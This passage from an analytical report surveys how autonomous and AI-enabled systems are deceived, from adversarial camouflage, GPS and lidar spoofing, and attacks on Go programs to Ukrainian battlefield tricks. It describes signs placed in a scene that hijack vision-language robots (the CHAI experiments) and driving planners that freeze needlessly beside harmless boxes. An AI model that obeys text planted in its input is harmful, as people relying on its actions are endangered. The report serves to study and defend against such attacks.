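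The upper bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from seven camera positions. If the decal either works in every pair from a given position or fails in all of them, the experiment amounts to seven trials and the upper bound rises to about 35 percent. Shrestha and colleagues also report three pairs taken from closer than the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in two of the three undecorated photographs, and the decal hid it in one of those two cases.

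Liu and colleagues report far more success. They covered a 1:18 scale model car with their pattern and photographed it from various angles and distances. The pattern succeeded 66 percent of the time against the detectors they had used to develop it, and 73 and 71 percent of the time against two other groups of detectors. These rates are about ten percentage points lower than those in their simulations.

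*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes printed patches on full-size cars seen from about 40 and 60 metres up. The patches reduced the detector's score to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. Shrestha and colleagues cite this paper as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results, but Woo and Lee conclude that the patches do transfer. In their table of physical results, Woo and Lee credit a 2022 study by Andrew Du and colleagues, so the data may not be new.

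| Study | Target | Attacker's access to the detector | View | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Full-size Jeep | Full in some tests, none in others | Mostly from 120 metres | No frame in which a patch worked as intended |
| Woo and Lee | Full-size cars | Full | From about 40 and 60 metres | Score at 20 to 75 percent of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models | Full | Equivalent to 21 to 49 metres | No success in 21 pairs |
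| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 scale model | Full for some detectors, none for others | Various distances and angles | 66 to 73 percent success |

Part of the disagreement comes from how each team defines success. Liu and colleagues count a success when the detector's confidence falls below 50 percent, but a weapon with a lower threshold would still attack at 45 percent. In Woo and Lee's weakest result, the score fell only to 75 percent of normal, which may leave the car well above the threshold. Hartnett and colleagues wanted the printed patch to do everything the digital one had done, a much stricter test.

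A flat patch or decal covers one surface, but Liu and colleagues changed the appearance of the whole car body. This left the detector less of the normal vehicle to recognise, which could explain much of their higher success rate.

Any unusual covering may confuse a detector to some extent, so controls are important. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decals defeated four detectors in 3 to 7 percent of cases, while an ordinary cargo marking of the same size did so in 1 to 5 percent. On three of the four detectors, the marking succeeded more than half as often as the decal. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern reduced average precision from 56 to 20 percent, and the adversarial one reduced it to 6 percent. Their physical tests compare cars with and without patches, and Liu and colleagues compare their pattern with the car's normal finish. Neither comparison shows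 how much an unusual but non-adversarial pattern would have confused the detector.

Distance has a large effect even in simulation. Against one model used to develop it, the decal from Shrestha and colleagues had a success rate of 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres. That roughly agrees with RAND's limit of 100 feet (about 30 metres), although the patterns and models differed. Liu and colleagues simulated distances of only 5 to 40 metres, and many of their views were from the side.

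Scale models make tests cheap and reproduce the geometry well, since a small car photographed from nearby fills as much of the picture as a real one far away. But indoor tests with models don't reproduce the surface of a full-size vehicle, the haze between it and the camera or the movement of an aircraft. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their bound as a result for real vehicles outdoors.

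Differences in attackers' knowledge of the model do not fully explain the differences in their results. Shrestha and colleagues and Woo and Lee both had full access to the detectors in their physical tests but got very different results. Liu and colleagues did slightly better against detectors they had no access to, though those detectors may have been easier to fool. Results can also vary greatly between models. In simulation, one decal succeeded against 77 percent of the vehicles that one model could normally find, but only 2 percent of those that another could. Its developers had used neither model to design it.

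A pattern is also less effective when it has to work in many situations. Shrestha and colleagues tested patterns on 24 simulated images. Patterns tailored to each image succeeded every time, while a single pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded 42 percent of the time. The pictures in research papers often show tailored patterns, but a real truck has to keep the same pattern in every frame a drone records.

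### Overstated or untested

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They couldn't reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had selected their best examples. Hartnett and colleagues add that simpler methods are often available, such as putting a bag over a stop sign so that a car misses it. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States write that academic attacks "may fail in real-world situations" and that hacking the system is often more practical if the attacker can get in.

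If cheap paint or netting works, an enemy may choose it over a sophisticated printed pattern, so armies have less reason to fear such patterns. That doesn't make the weapon more trustworthy, because a drone that misses a truck under a net has failed just as badly as one that misses a truck with a printed pattern.

Another view is that nobody has tested the threat properly. Shrestha and colleagues say that neither their study nor the two earlier ones they discuss had enough trials to measure the gap between simulation and reality. They estimate that about 100 pairs of photographs from a fixed position would be enough to distinguish a 12 percent success rate from zero, and they would repeat the test outdoors with a full-size vehicle. None of the four physical studies tested a model used in an actual weapon. Reports of striped trucks in Ukraine don't provide that evidence, though DARPA's SABER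 programme may help to.

The published evidence supports a limited version of RAND's conclusion. A flat printed patch is an unreliable way to hide a vehicle from a detector far overhead, and an army that depended on one would be taking a serious risk. The evidence is much weaker for patterns that cover a whole vehicle, for drones at close range and for patterns meant to attract fire, which RAND didn't study. It is more accurate to call those cases untested.

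### How far sensor fusion helps

A printed pattern that confuses a camera has no effect on a radar. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining sensors, and expect that an enemy would find it much harder to deceive three kinds at once. They base this on their separate experiments and on a fatal accident that involved no enemy, but they didn't test a combined system.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car with automated driving software struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. The software also changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it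 discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been, so it couldn't predict the collision. Uber later changed the software to keep that record, and US investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good system should track each object over time, even when its sensors give conflicting identifications. This would also help against a patch that works only at close range, because the system would retain its detection of the vehicle from further away. Even a drone with a single camera could do this, and it could also examine each frame at several sizes, which Zhang and colleagues recommend because patches are so sensitive to scale.

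The designer has to choose a rule for what the system does when its sensors disagree. Suppose that each of three sensors misses 10 percent of real targets and accepts 10 percent of other objects as targets, and that their errors are independent. The table compares three rules, first without interference and then when an opponent reliably fools one sensor.

| Sensors that must agree before an attack | Real targets missed | Missed if the opponent blinds one sensor | Other objects attacked | Attacked if a decoy fools one sensor |
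|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 27 percent | 100 percent |
| Two of three | 2.8 percent | 19 percent | 2.8 percent | 19 percent |
| All three | 27 percent | 100 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |

If any one of the three sensors can trigger an attack, a vehicle is very hard to hide, but a decoy needs to fool only one sensor. If all three must agree, decoys rarely work, but an opponent can hide a vehicle by defeating one sensor. A majority vote gives some protection against both, but in this example fooling one sensor still raises the chance of either missing a vehicle or attacking a decoy from about 3 percent to 19 percent.

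The extra sensors also add cost and weight, and a cheap attack drone may carry only a camera.

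## Experiments: false sensor signals and induced behavioural failures

A machine can label every object correctly and still fail because it miscalculates its own position or treats something harmless as a danger. Researchers have induced both kinds of failure, mostly in civilian drones, cars and game-playing programs.

### A drone that descended because it seemed to be rising

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals. In 2012 the civilian signals carried no proof of where they came from, so a receiver could accept a good imitation as real. On 19 June that year, a team from the University of Texas tested this on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* reports that the Department of Homeland Security agreed to the test on condition that the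 team supplied everything, including the drone. The team chose an $80,000 Hornet Mini, a small helicopter that police forces use, and did not modify it.

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes demonstrations in which a drone hovering at a height of about 18 metres received false signals from a transmitter on a hilltop 620 metres away. The drone's receiver accepted them at once. The signals then indicated that the drone was drifting, so the autopilot compensated by flying it the opposite way. In the last three demonstrations, the signals indicated a climb, so the drone dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

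The drone also had an altimeter, and its software ignored the satellite receiver's height reading. But the software still used the receiver's vertical speed reading to predict the drone's next height, and that was enough to pull the drone down. Sensor fusion therefore gave less protection than a list of the drone's sensors would suggest.

UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) presents the test as the first of its kind, but the test showed only short-term control. To steer a drone this way, an attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment and anticipate how the autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues found that making a drone crash was much easier than steering it. The device cost less than $1,000, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012), but the attack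 was harder than the price suggests. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew enough to build one from scratch, and each would need about a year.

The result applies to weapons with civilian receivers, but not directly to weapons that rely on encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to imitate. It may also apply to a weapon that falls back on civilian signals when jamming blocks the encrypted ones. Some experts suggested this had happened to a CIA drone that Iran captured in December 2011, after an Iranian engineer claimed to have misled it with false coordinates. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable.

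Autonomous weapons are often limited in where they may attack. A false position could send such a weapon off course, and could also cause it to hold fire inside the permitted area or attack outside it.

Shepard and colleagues wanted drones to detect false signals and switch to a mode that doesn't need satellites, though they warned that no defence was foolproof. They recommended requiring non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kilograms) to be resistant to spoofing. This rule wouldn't have covered the Hornet Mini, the drone they had spoofed, which weighs about 10 pounds.

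### Phantom obstacles for laser sensors

Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which times the echoes of its laser pulses. An attacker with another laser can add false echoes, so that the sensor registers points where there is nothing. In early experiments, Petit and colleagues created false points farther from the lidar than their own device, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). Shin and colleagues later also created points closer than the device. This made the attack more serious, because a car must respond immediately to an obstacle just ahead.

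*Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) summarises a study in which false echoes made a car brake in one case and kept a car from moving in another. It also describes work in which lasers hid real objects from the sensor.

*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, traces each attack from the sensor to its effect on the road. Hiding an obstacle leads to a collision only if the attacker sustains the false signal and makes it take effect at close range, and the car's fusion software lets the lidar outweigh the other sensors. Other attacks corrupt the car's estimate of its own movement, which can make it drift or leave the road.

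Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature, and reject echoes that don't match. This should make it harder to place a phantom at a chosen spot, but it can't recover real echoes that strong interference has drowned out. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) cites a study that improved spoofing for contemporary lidars, so the newer designs are not immune to an attacker who adapts. For armed forces, these results matter more for driverless ground vehicles than for cheap attack drones that carry only a camera.

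### Cars that stop for harmless objects

An opponent may be able to make an autonomous vehicle fail without deceiving its sensors. A self-driving car's planning software uses the objects the sensors have detected to decide whether to drive on, stop or change lanes. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which this software needlessly stops the car or abandons a lane change.

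The researchers first wrote down what a car should be able to ignore. For example, an object entirely off the road shouldn't stop a car in an empty lane. Their testing program then placed boxes, bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles in simulated traffic within those limits. It kept the arrangements that came closest to causing a wrong decision and varied them further.

The program found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, in an average of 46 seconds each. A conventional testing tool found none of them in 24 hours. Seven of the flaws could stop a car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. One looked like a programming mistake, and the other eight came from deliberate caution, such as wide safety margins and pessimistic assumptions about what pedestrians and other vehicles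 would do.

In one simulation, cardboard boxes stood off the road on both sides of a clear lane. The software added a safety margin around each box, calculated that the remaining space was too narrow and stopped the car about 10 metres away. The car was still there half an hour later, and Wan and colleagues confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. In another simulation, parked bicycles kept a car waiting at an empty junction because the software counted them as traffic that had arrived first. In a third, a vehicle following close behind made the car give up changing lanes.

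There is less evidence from real roads. Wan and colleagues marked out a lane in a car park, put a box and a rubbish bin beside it, and recorded lidar data from a real car, which a person drove for safety. When they ran Autoware's software on the recording, it decided to stop in every frame. The wrong decision therefore doesn't depend on simulated sensor data, but the test didn't show the software actually stopping a car. The researchers could also read the source code, which an enemy would rarely have.

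People can discover this kind of caution without the code. Wan and colleagues cite reports that human drivers "bullied" self-driving cars, for instance by taking advantage of Waymo cars that were slow to pull away from stop signs. A Waymo car also got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that weren't blocking its way, and remote operators tried to help twice but made things worse. Wan and colleagues suspect a planning fault because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but there was no official explanation.

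### How a safety rule becomes a way to disable the machine

These flaws are hard to remove because the caution has a purpose. Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. Software that minimises expected harm should then stop whenever it estimates the chance of a collision at more than 1 in 10,000. An opponent only has to raise that estimate to 1 in 5,000 to stop the car, even though it would have passed safely 4,999 times out of 5,000.

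The Apollo and Autoware planners use fixed margins instead of calculating such odds, but the margins reflect the same preference. They make sense as long as unnecessary stops are rare and do little harm, as they are when boxes end up at the roadside by accident. An opponent can make the stops frequent and choose where they happen. Wan and colleagues mention motorway exits, where a sudden stop could cause a crash, and the road outside a fire station.

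Smaller margins would make a car harder for an attacker to stop but might also make it hit more people. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room, and trying to detect suspicious arrangements of objects. They didn't build or test either remedy.

An army could make its systems less cautious. A driverless supply truck that stops in an ambush may be destroyed, so stopping is no longer the low-risk choice, and minor damage matters little to a munition that destroys itself anyway. The exact flaws in Apollo and Autoware are therefore unlikely to recur in an attack drone. But weapons also have cautious rules about when to hold fire, which are meant to protect civilians and friendly troops. One is the Pentagon's requirement that a weapon end an engagement or consult the operator when time runs out. Loosening such a rule would make the weapon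 harder to disable but increase the risk to people who aren't targets.

### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

Engineers wrote the rules in those planners by hand, but a program that learns its own tactics can have weaknesses that nobody put there. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human.

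In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could submit any position to its neural network and see the output, but couldn't inspect the weights. The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead.

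Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained a new attacker, which induced KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

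KataGo could beat professionals, but it lost to the attacker, a poor Go player that even amateurs could beat. KataGo's victories over strong opponents had not revealed that it was vulnerable to this kind of attack. In game theory terms, the attacker's results set a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, and a better attacker might show it to be higher.

The ring attack also worked against several other strong Go programs, including some trained separately, which shows that independently developed software can share a failure. Finding the weakness took a great deal of computing, but human experts then learned the method and beat the programs without a computer's help.

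### Repairs that held only against the old attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that showed the ring attack. Later versions defended well against the original attacker. Retraining likewise restored the score of RAND's radar detector against reflectors, but nobody then tried a new trick on it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) took that step with Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new attackers against KataGo's improved versions and against two defences of their own.

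In the first of these, a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the second, the researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table shows how often new attackers won. A higher number in the third column means the defending program looked further ahead before each move.

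| Repair | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 version | Making KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91 percent |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 percent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42 percent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81 percent |
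| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4 percent |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78 percent |

The repairs helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defender looked further ahead. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, also reports that another attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 percent as KataGo's search increased. But every repaired program still lost often to at least one new attacker, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variations about equally easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle.

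Training a defender to resist a known attack that never changes took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders to resist them, which limited how many attacks the defender could practise against. Yet the separately trained attacker needed less than 5 percent of the computing that had gone into the final defender. A defender has to prepare for methods it hasn't yet encountered, and an attacker needs only one of them to work.

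The KataGo project released strong new networks in March and April 2026, and nobody seems to have published a test of them against newly trained attackers. The attacks on the 2024 version don't show that the new networks are vulnerable, but past repairs give little reason to assume they are safe.

In July 2026, the South Korean Go player Shin Jin-seo lost the first game of a match against the program KataGo, then won the next two by avoiding fights and concentrating on territory, as reported in Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). Shin had a head start of two stones, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The head start gave Shin an estimated 99 percent chance of winning the deciding game before it began, so playing quietly was a sensible way to protect his lead and doesn't suggest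 that he had found a blind spot in KataGo.

Weapons are harder to attack this way than Go programs in one respect, because an army would seldom have an exact copy to practise against. In other respects they are easier to attack. An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, while an enemy in the field can change almost anything in the scene. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always trying to win, whereas a target-recognition model may have learned only from pictures of vehicles whose crews weren't trying to fool it. The closest military equivalent to KataGo is software that learns to manoeuvre against an opponent, such as the program that flew the X-62A in mock dogfights. Such a program could have a good record against human pilots and still lose reliably to an odd manoeuvre.

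### Robots that obey signs

Some experimental robots and drones send their camera images to a language-and-vision model, which interprets the scene and chooses an action, expressed in words. Developers hope that such models will handle situations that simpler systems were not trained on. Because the models receive their orders as text and can also read text in the scene, they may treat a stranger's sign as an instruction.

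*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could mislead a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and a debris-covered one for an emergency landing. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. When the researchers added a sign to the debris-covered roof declaring it safe, the drone landed there in 92 percent of runs. In about 92 percent of cases in a test with still images, signs misled a system that searches for a particular vehicle from the air.

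They also tested a small real robot car with another vehicle blocking its path, photographing the scene from the car and recording the model's command. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly output a command to drive forward in 4 percent of cases. The rate rose to 88 percent with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5 percent with a sign beside the obstacle. For InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, the rate was 17 percent without a sign, 54 percent with one on the obstacle and 42 percent with one beside it.

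GPT-4o probably did worse because it was better at reading. Burbano and colleagues suggest this is why signs developed on one set of images also worked so well on it in new scenes. In one case, its explanation included both the risk of a collision if the car moved and the sign as a reason to think moving was safe. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer, because the added capability may give an opponent another way to influence it.

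The attackers had the advantages of knowing the model's task and instructions and being able to test many signs in advance. Simple signs sometimes failed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, so the success rates may be quite different for a robot built today.

Telling a robot to ignore all text would make it miss real warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers asked a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o to put a toy in a box, and it ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In a second trial, stray words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a harmless task. Making the system generally more or less responsive to text would have fixed only one of these errors. The researchers' filter corrected both, but two demonstrations don't establish an error rate.

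Burbano and colleagues reject a rule that robots should accept only authenticated instructions, because it would fail on public streets, where a driverless car must respond to a road worker it has never encountered. But armed forces can adopt such a rule because they know who may give a weapon orders. Horowitz's account suggests that language models weren't choosing targets for the Pentagon's weapons, so the immediate risk is to robots that carry supplies or search buildings.

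Some markings in the scene would still have to influence a weapon's decisions. A weapon that is supposed to spare ambulances has to respond to a red cross, and an enemy could paint one on an ammunition truck. The law of war forbids this misuse, but the weapon can't detect a violation from the symbol alone.

### Is "panic" the right word?

To an opponent, a car that stops for cardboard boxes resembles an elephant that runs from pigs, because in both cases something that poses little danger takes a powerful asset out of action. The comparison helps predict what an opponent will try, but the failures differ in what happened and in how well they are documented.

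| Response | Animals in war | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Rarely mentioned in the accounts of elephants | Driving software, in simulation and on recorded sensor data |
| Giving up a task | Popular accounts of Soviet dogs that turned back from tanks | Driving software that abandoned lane changes, and a robot arm that refused a task |
| Fleeing | Elephants at Megara and Zama | No clear case |
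| Harming its own side | Elephants at the Hydaspes and Zama | Patriot shootdowns in 2003, which no enemy is known to have provoked |

The Texas drone's autopilot was steering to hold its assigned position, but it was using incorrect location data. As a result, the drone moved away from that position, which might look like fleeing.

"Over-caution" describes the cars' failure more accurately than "panic". A panicking animal stops doing what its trainers taught it, but the driving software did exactly what its programmers had written. This affects the remedy. A frightened elephant might calm down after a while, and Antigonus could hope that his elephants would get used to pigs, but software that doesn't learn in use will keep stopping for the same boxes until someone changes the rule. "Panic" is also a poor description of the other cases, because false information deceived the Texas drone and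 the sign-reading robots, and KataGo had a blind spot.

Panic also spreads from one animal to another. Identical machines can fail at the same time without any such spread, but they can also affect one another indirectly, since a stopped car blocks the one behind it.

The experiments offer the least evidence for the worst result, in which an opponent provokes a weapon into attacking its own side. The drones, cars and robots tested were unarmed. The Patriot accidents show that a weapon system can destroy friendly aircraft by mistake, but to cause this deliberately, an opponent would have to make friendly forces resemble targets or make the weapon miscalculate where it was allowed to attack. Such deception could be more dangerous than the panic of an animal such as an elephant, which tramples whoever is close, because an air-defence missile can hit a friendly aircraft many kilometres away,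 whose crew may not know that anything has gone wrong.

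## Field reports: paint, dummies, decoy drones and false navigation signals

Most public reports since 2022 of soldiers trying to deceive drones and missiles come from the war in Ukraine. Photographs and videos show what the soldiers built or painted, but observers usually have to infer why. Claims about how well these efforts worked come mainly from the two armies or their supporters. In many cases a person still chose the target, so a trick that worked may have deceived that person rather than a machine.

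### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed an unusual covering on Tu-95 bombers at the Russian air base Engels-2. Sharper images showed that it was made of tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might confuse cruise missiles that use image matching, which compares what the missile's sensor picks up with a stored picture of the target. The article said it was unknown how well this worked.

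In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of how AI can fail. With tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this as official confirmation of the image-matching theory.

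Moore's quoted words only partly support that account. He was explaining a weakness of computer vision, and the quotation doesn't mention a Russian order or a missile that missed. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, notes that the comment was part of a wider discussion of AI models and data sets.

Moore's comment is also about trained models, while the theory is about image matching. Tyres could disturb both, but success against one wouldn't prove success against the other. The tyres may have had another use, since Business Insider reports that some observers thought they were shields. The satellite images show that Russia covered its aircraft, and Moore's comment makes it plausible that the tyres were meant to confuse seekers, but neither shows whether they ever saved an aircraft.

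### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian army trucks with bold white patterns over their dark paint. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* dates an early report to 30 May. By 1 June, Newdick had found two makes of heavy truck and at least two designs, one with stripes and one with swirls. The Ukrainian news report *Помогают украинским дронам* (24 Канал, 2026) places the trucks on a road that Ukrainian drones were attacking, which runs from Crimea through Mariupol to Russia's Rostov region.

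Journalists called the paint "dazzle camouflage", after a scheme that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Submarine crews had to estimate a ship's speed and course by eye before firing, and Wilkinson's patterns, which weren't meant to hide the ships, made those estimates harder.

The evidence of the Russian army's intent is fairly good but indirect. Pro-Russian military bloggers who shared the pictures described the paint as an attempt to confuse drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. One of them named the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine had begun using that spring against supply vehicles behind the front. Such bloggers often have contacts in the army, but they don't speak for it. One blogger also doubted that the paint would affect modern software.

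Todd Humphreys, whose team in Texas spoofed a drone in 2012, said in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that zebra stripes might confuse a drone's AI because the paint pushes the trucks outside the model's training distribution. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, added that Russian trucks might be especially affected because they often share the same camouflage and markings, which a model may have learned as part of what makes a truck Russian. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) summarises De Cubber's interview with the broadcaster RFE/RL.

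This explanation gives good reason to expect some effect, but doesn't show how large it would be. A model that relies heavily on dark green paint would lose an important cue, while one that relies on the outline of the cab and wheels would lose much less. Printed patterns have also had mixed results in trials, none of which used the software in a Hornet.

Paint is so cheap that a commander could reasonably order it on a guess, so the army's decision to paint the trucks isn't evidence that it works, either. If a truck and its load were worth $100,000, a $200 paint job would only need to lower the chance of losing them by 0.2 percentage points to pay for itself. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that painting the trucks suits a war of attrition, in which each side accumulates small advantages and forces the other to adapt.

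### The short life of a paint scheme

Humphreys expects any particular paint job to have "a brief shelf life" because developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians would then change the paint, and the cycle would start again. Chapple applies this to any vivid pattern in *Zebra Trucks*, the original RFE/RL report. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government platform for defence technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers kept adapting. This fits the cycle Humphreys describes, but the spokesperson gave no dates that would show how long each round takes.

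A paint scheme works from the day the first painted truck appears until drones carry a model that can recognise it. To reach that point, the Ukrainians must notice the paint, collect pictures, retrain the model and install it. They noticed the paint almost immediately, because the stripes were so conspicuous that photographs spread within days.

Collecting thousands of images may take longer. If each painted truck yields ten usable pictures a week, 20 trucks would supply 2,000 in ten weeks, and 200 trucks would supply them in one. So the more widely the army uses a scheme, the sooner the other side can learn it. Newdick points out that developers can also train models rapidly in a digital environment, where painting stripes on a simulated truck takes little effort.

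Retraining and installing the model should then be quick. If a software fix takes days to weeks, as RAND estimates, the first striped trucks may have had an advantage for only a few weeks.

The side that paints its trucks can switch to a new pattern. Newdick cites Moore's warning that programmers could spend a great deal of time on computer vision and gain very little once the pattern changed. But repainting also takes time and work, because crews have to bring in trucks scattered along hundreds of kilometres of road, while developers can send one update to every drone.

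Developers could try to end the cycle by training a model on trucks in so many paint schemes that paint stops affecting its score. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard unlimited patterns would be to overcome. There is reason for caution, because Go programs that learned to stop particular ring attacks then lost to variations. Paint may be an easier case, though, because it changes only a truck's surface, not its size, outline or movement.

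### Heat, human eyes and drones that hunt stripes

Stripes affect visible-light cameras, but according to Newdick, infrared sensors may not pick them up, especially at longer wavelengths. Marijan made the same objection and expected the paint to give very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, told France 24 that the result would also depend on how a drone combines its cameras with its thermal sensors, and on whether the paint reduces a truck's heat signature.

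Whether painted stripes protect a truck could depend on how a drone combines its camera and thermal sensor. A warm engine would give the truck away if either sensor could trigger an attack, but not if both had to detect a target. Marijan understood that Ukrainian drones used both kinds of sensor, but neither she nor Reynolds described how the drones combined them.

People can also see the stripes, probably more easily than standard green paint. Newdick therefore thinks the paint helps only where no human is likely to look, even through a drone's camera. That would limit its value considerably, because people still made most of the decisions. The Brave1 spokesperson told RFE/RL that drone strikes were "always authorized by a human". Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that remote operators were still flying battlefield drones in July,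 and predicts that AI will do more of the work as the number of drones grows.

The Hornet is harder to classify. Its software can mark possible targets for an operator to confirm or change, and one operator can supervise several drones. Some experts told RFE/RL that it might be able to find and strike targets without an operator. Even if an operator confirms each attack, the paint can still protect the truck by preventing the software from marking it, because an operator supervising several drones may not notice what the software has missed.

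Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone's software marks 90 percent of plain trucks but only 60 percent of striped ones. An operator watching the video independently notices 30 percent of plain trucks and 80 percent of striped ones. Together they miss 7 percent of plain trucks (0.1 × 0.7) and 8 percent of striped ones (0.4 × 0.2), so the paint makes almost no difference. If the operator is too busy to watch, the software alone misses 10 percent of plain trucks and 40 percent of striped ones. How well the paint works could therefore depend on whether the operator is paying attention.

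Ukraine also has drones that do not use an AI model. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that jamming first pushed developers towards autonomy and later pushed Ukraine back to the older method of controlling drones through a cable. The pilot keeps a clear picture despite the jamming and can recognise a striped truck.

Newdick warns of a more serious danger to the Russian crews, which is that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle that carries them must be Russian. The paint would then help drones find the vehicles it was meant to protect. Marijan warns that civilians could also be at risk, since a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

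Claims about whether the stripes work are partisan. Ukrainian drone operators dismiss them as a visual trick with no real effect on the fighting, according to the Slovak television report *„Zebry“ na fronte* (ta3, 2026). 24 Канал goes further, claiming in its headline that the paint helps Ukrainian drones. The operators have direct experience, but they also have good reason to discourage the Russians from trying anything that works, and they would not know about striped trucks that their software missed.

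Neither side has published hit rates for trucks with and without the paint. Even if the paint halved the share of trucks that drones destroyed, from 20 percent to 10 percent, analysts would need records of about 200 striped trucks and 200 plain ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare trucks on similar roads, because an army may paint the trucks on its most dangerous routes first, which would make the paint look less effective than it is.

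### Dummy soldiers, launchers and tanks

On 8 November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) described footage of mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine. The mannequins imitated mobile fire teams, the small groups of soldiers Russia had stationed along its supply routes to shoot down drones. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) says a pro-war Russian channel showed the dummies. If so, sources sympathetic to each side agree that the dummies exist.

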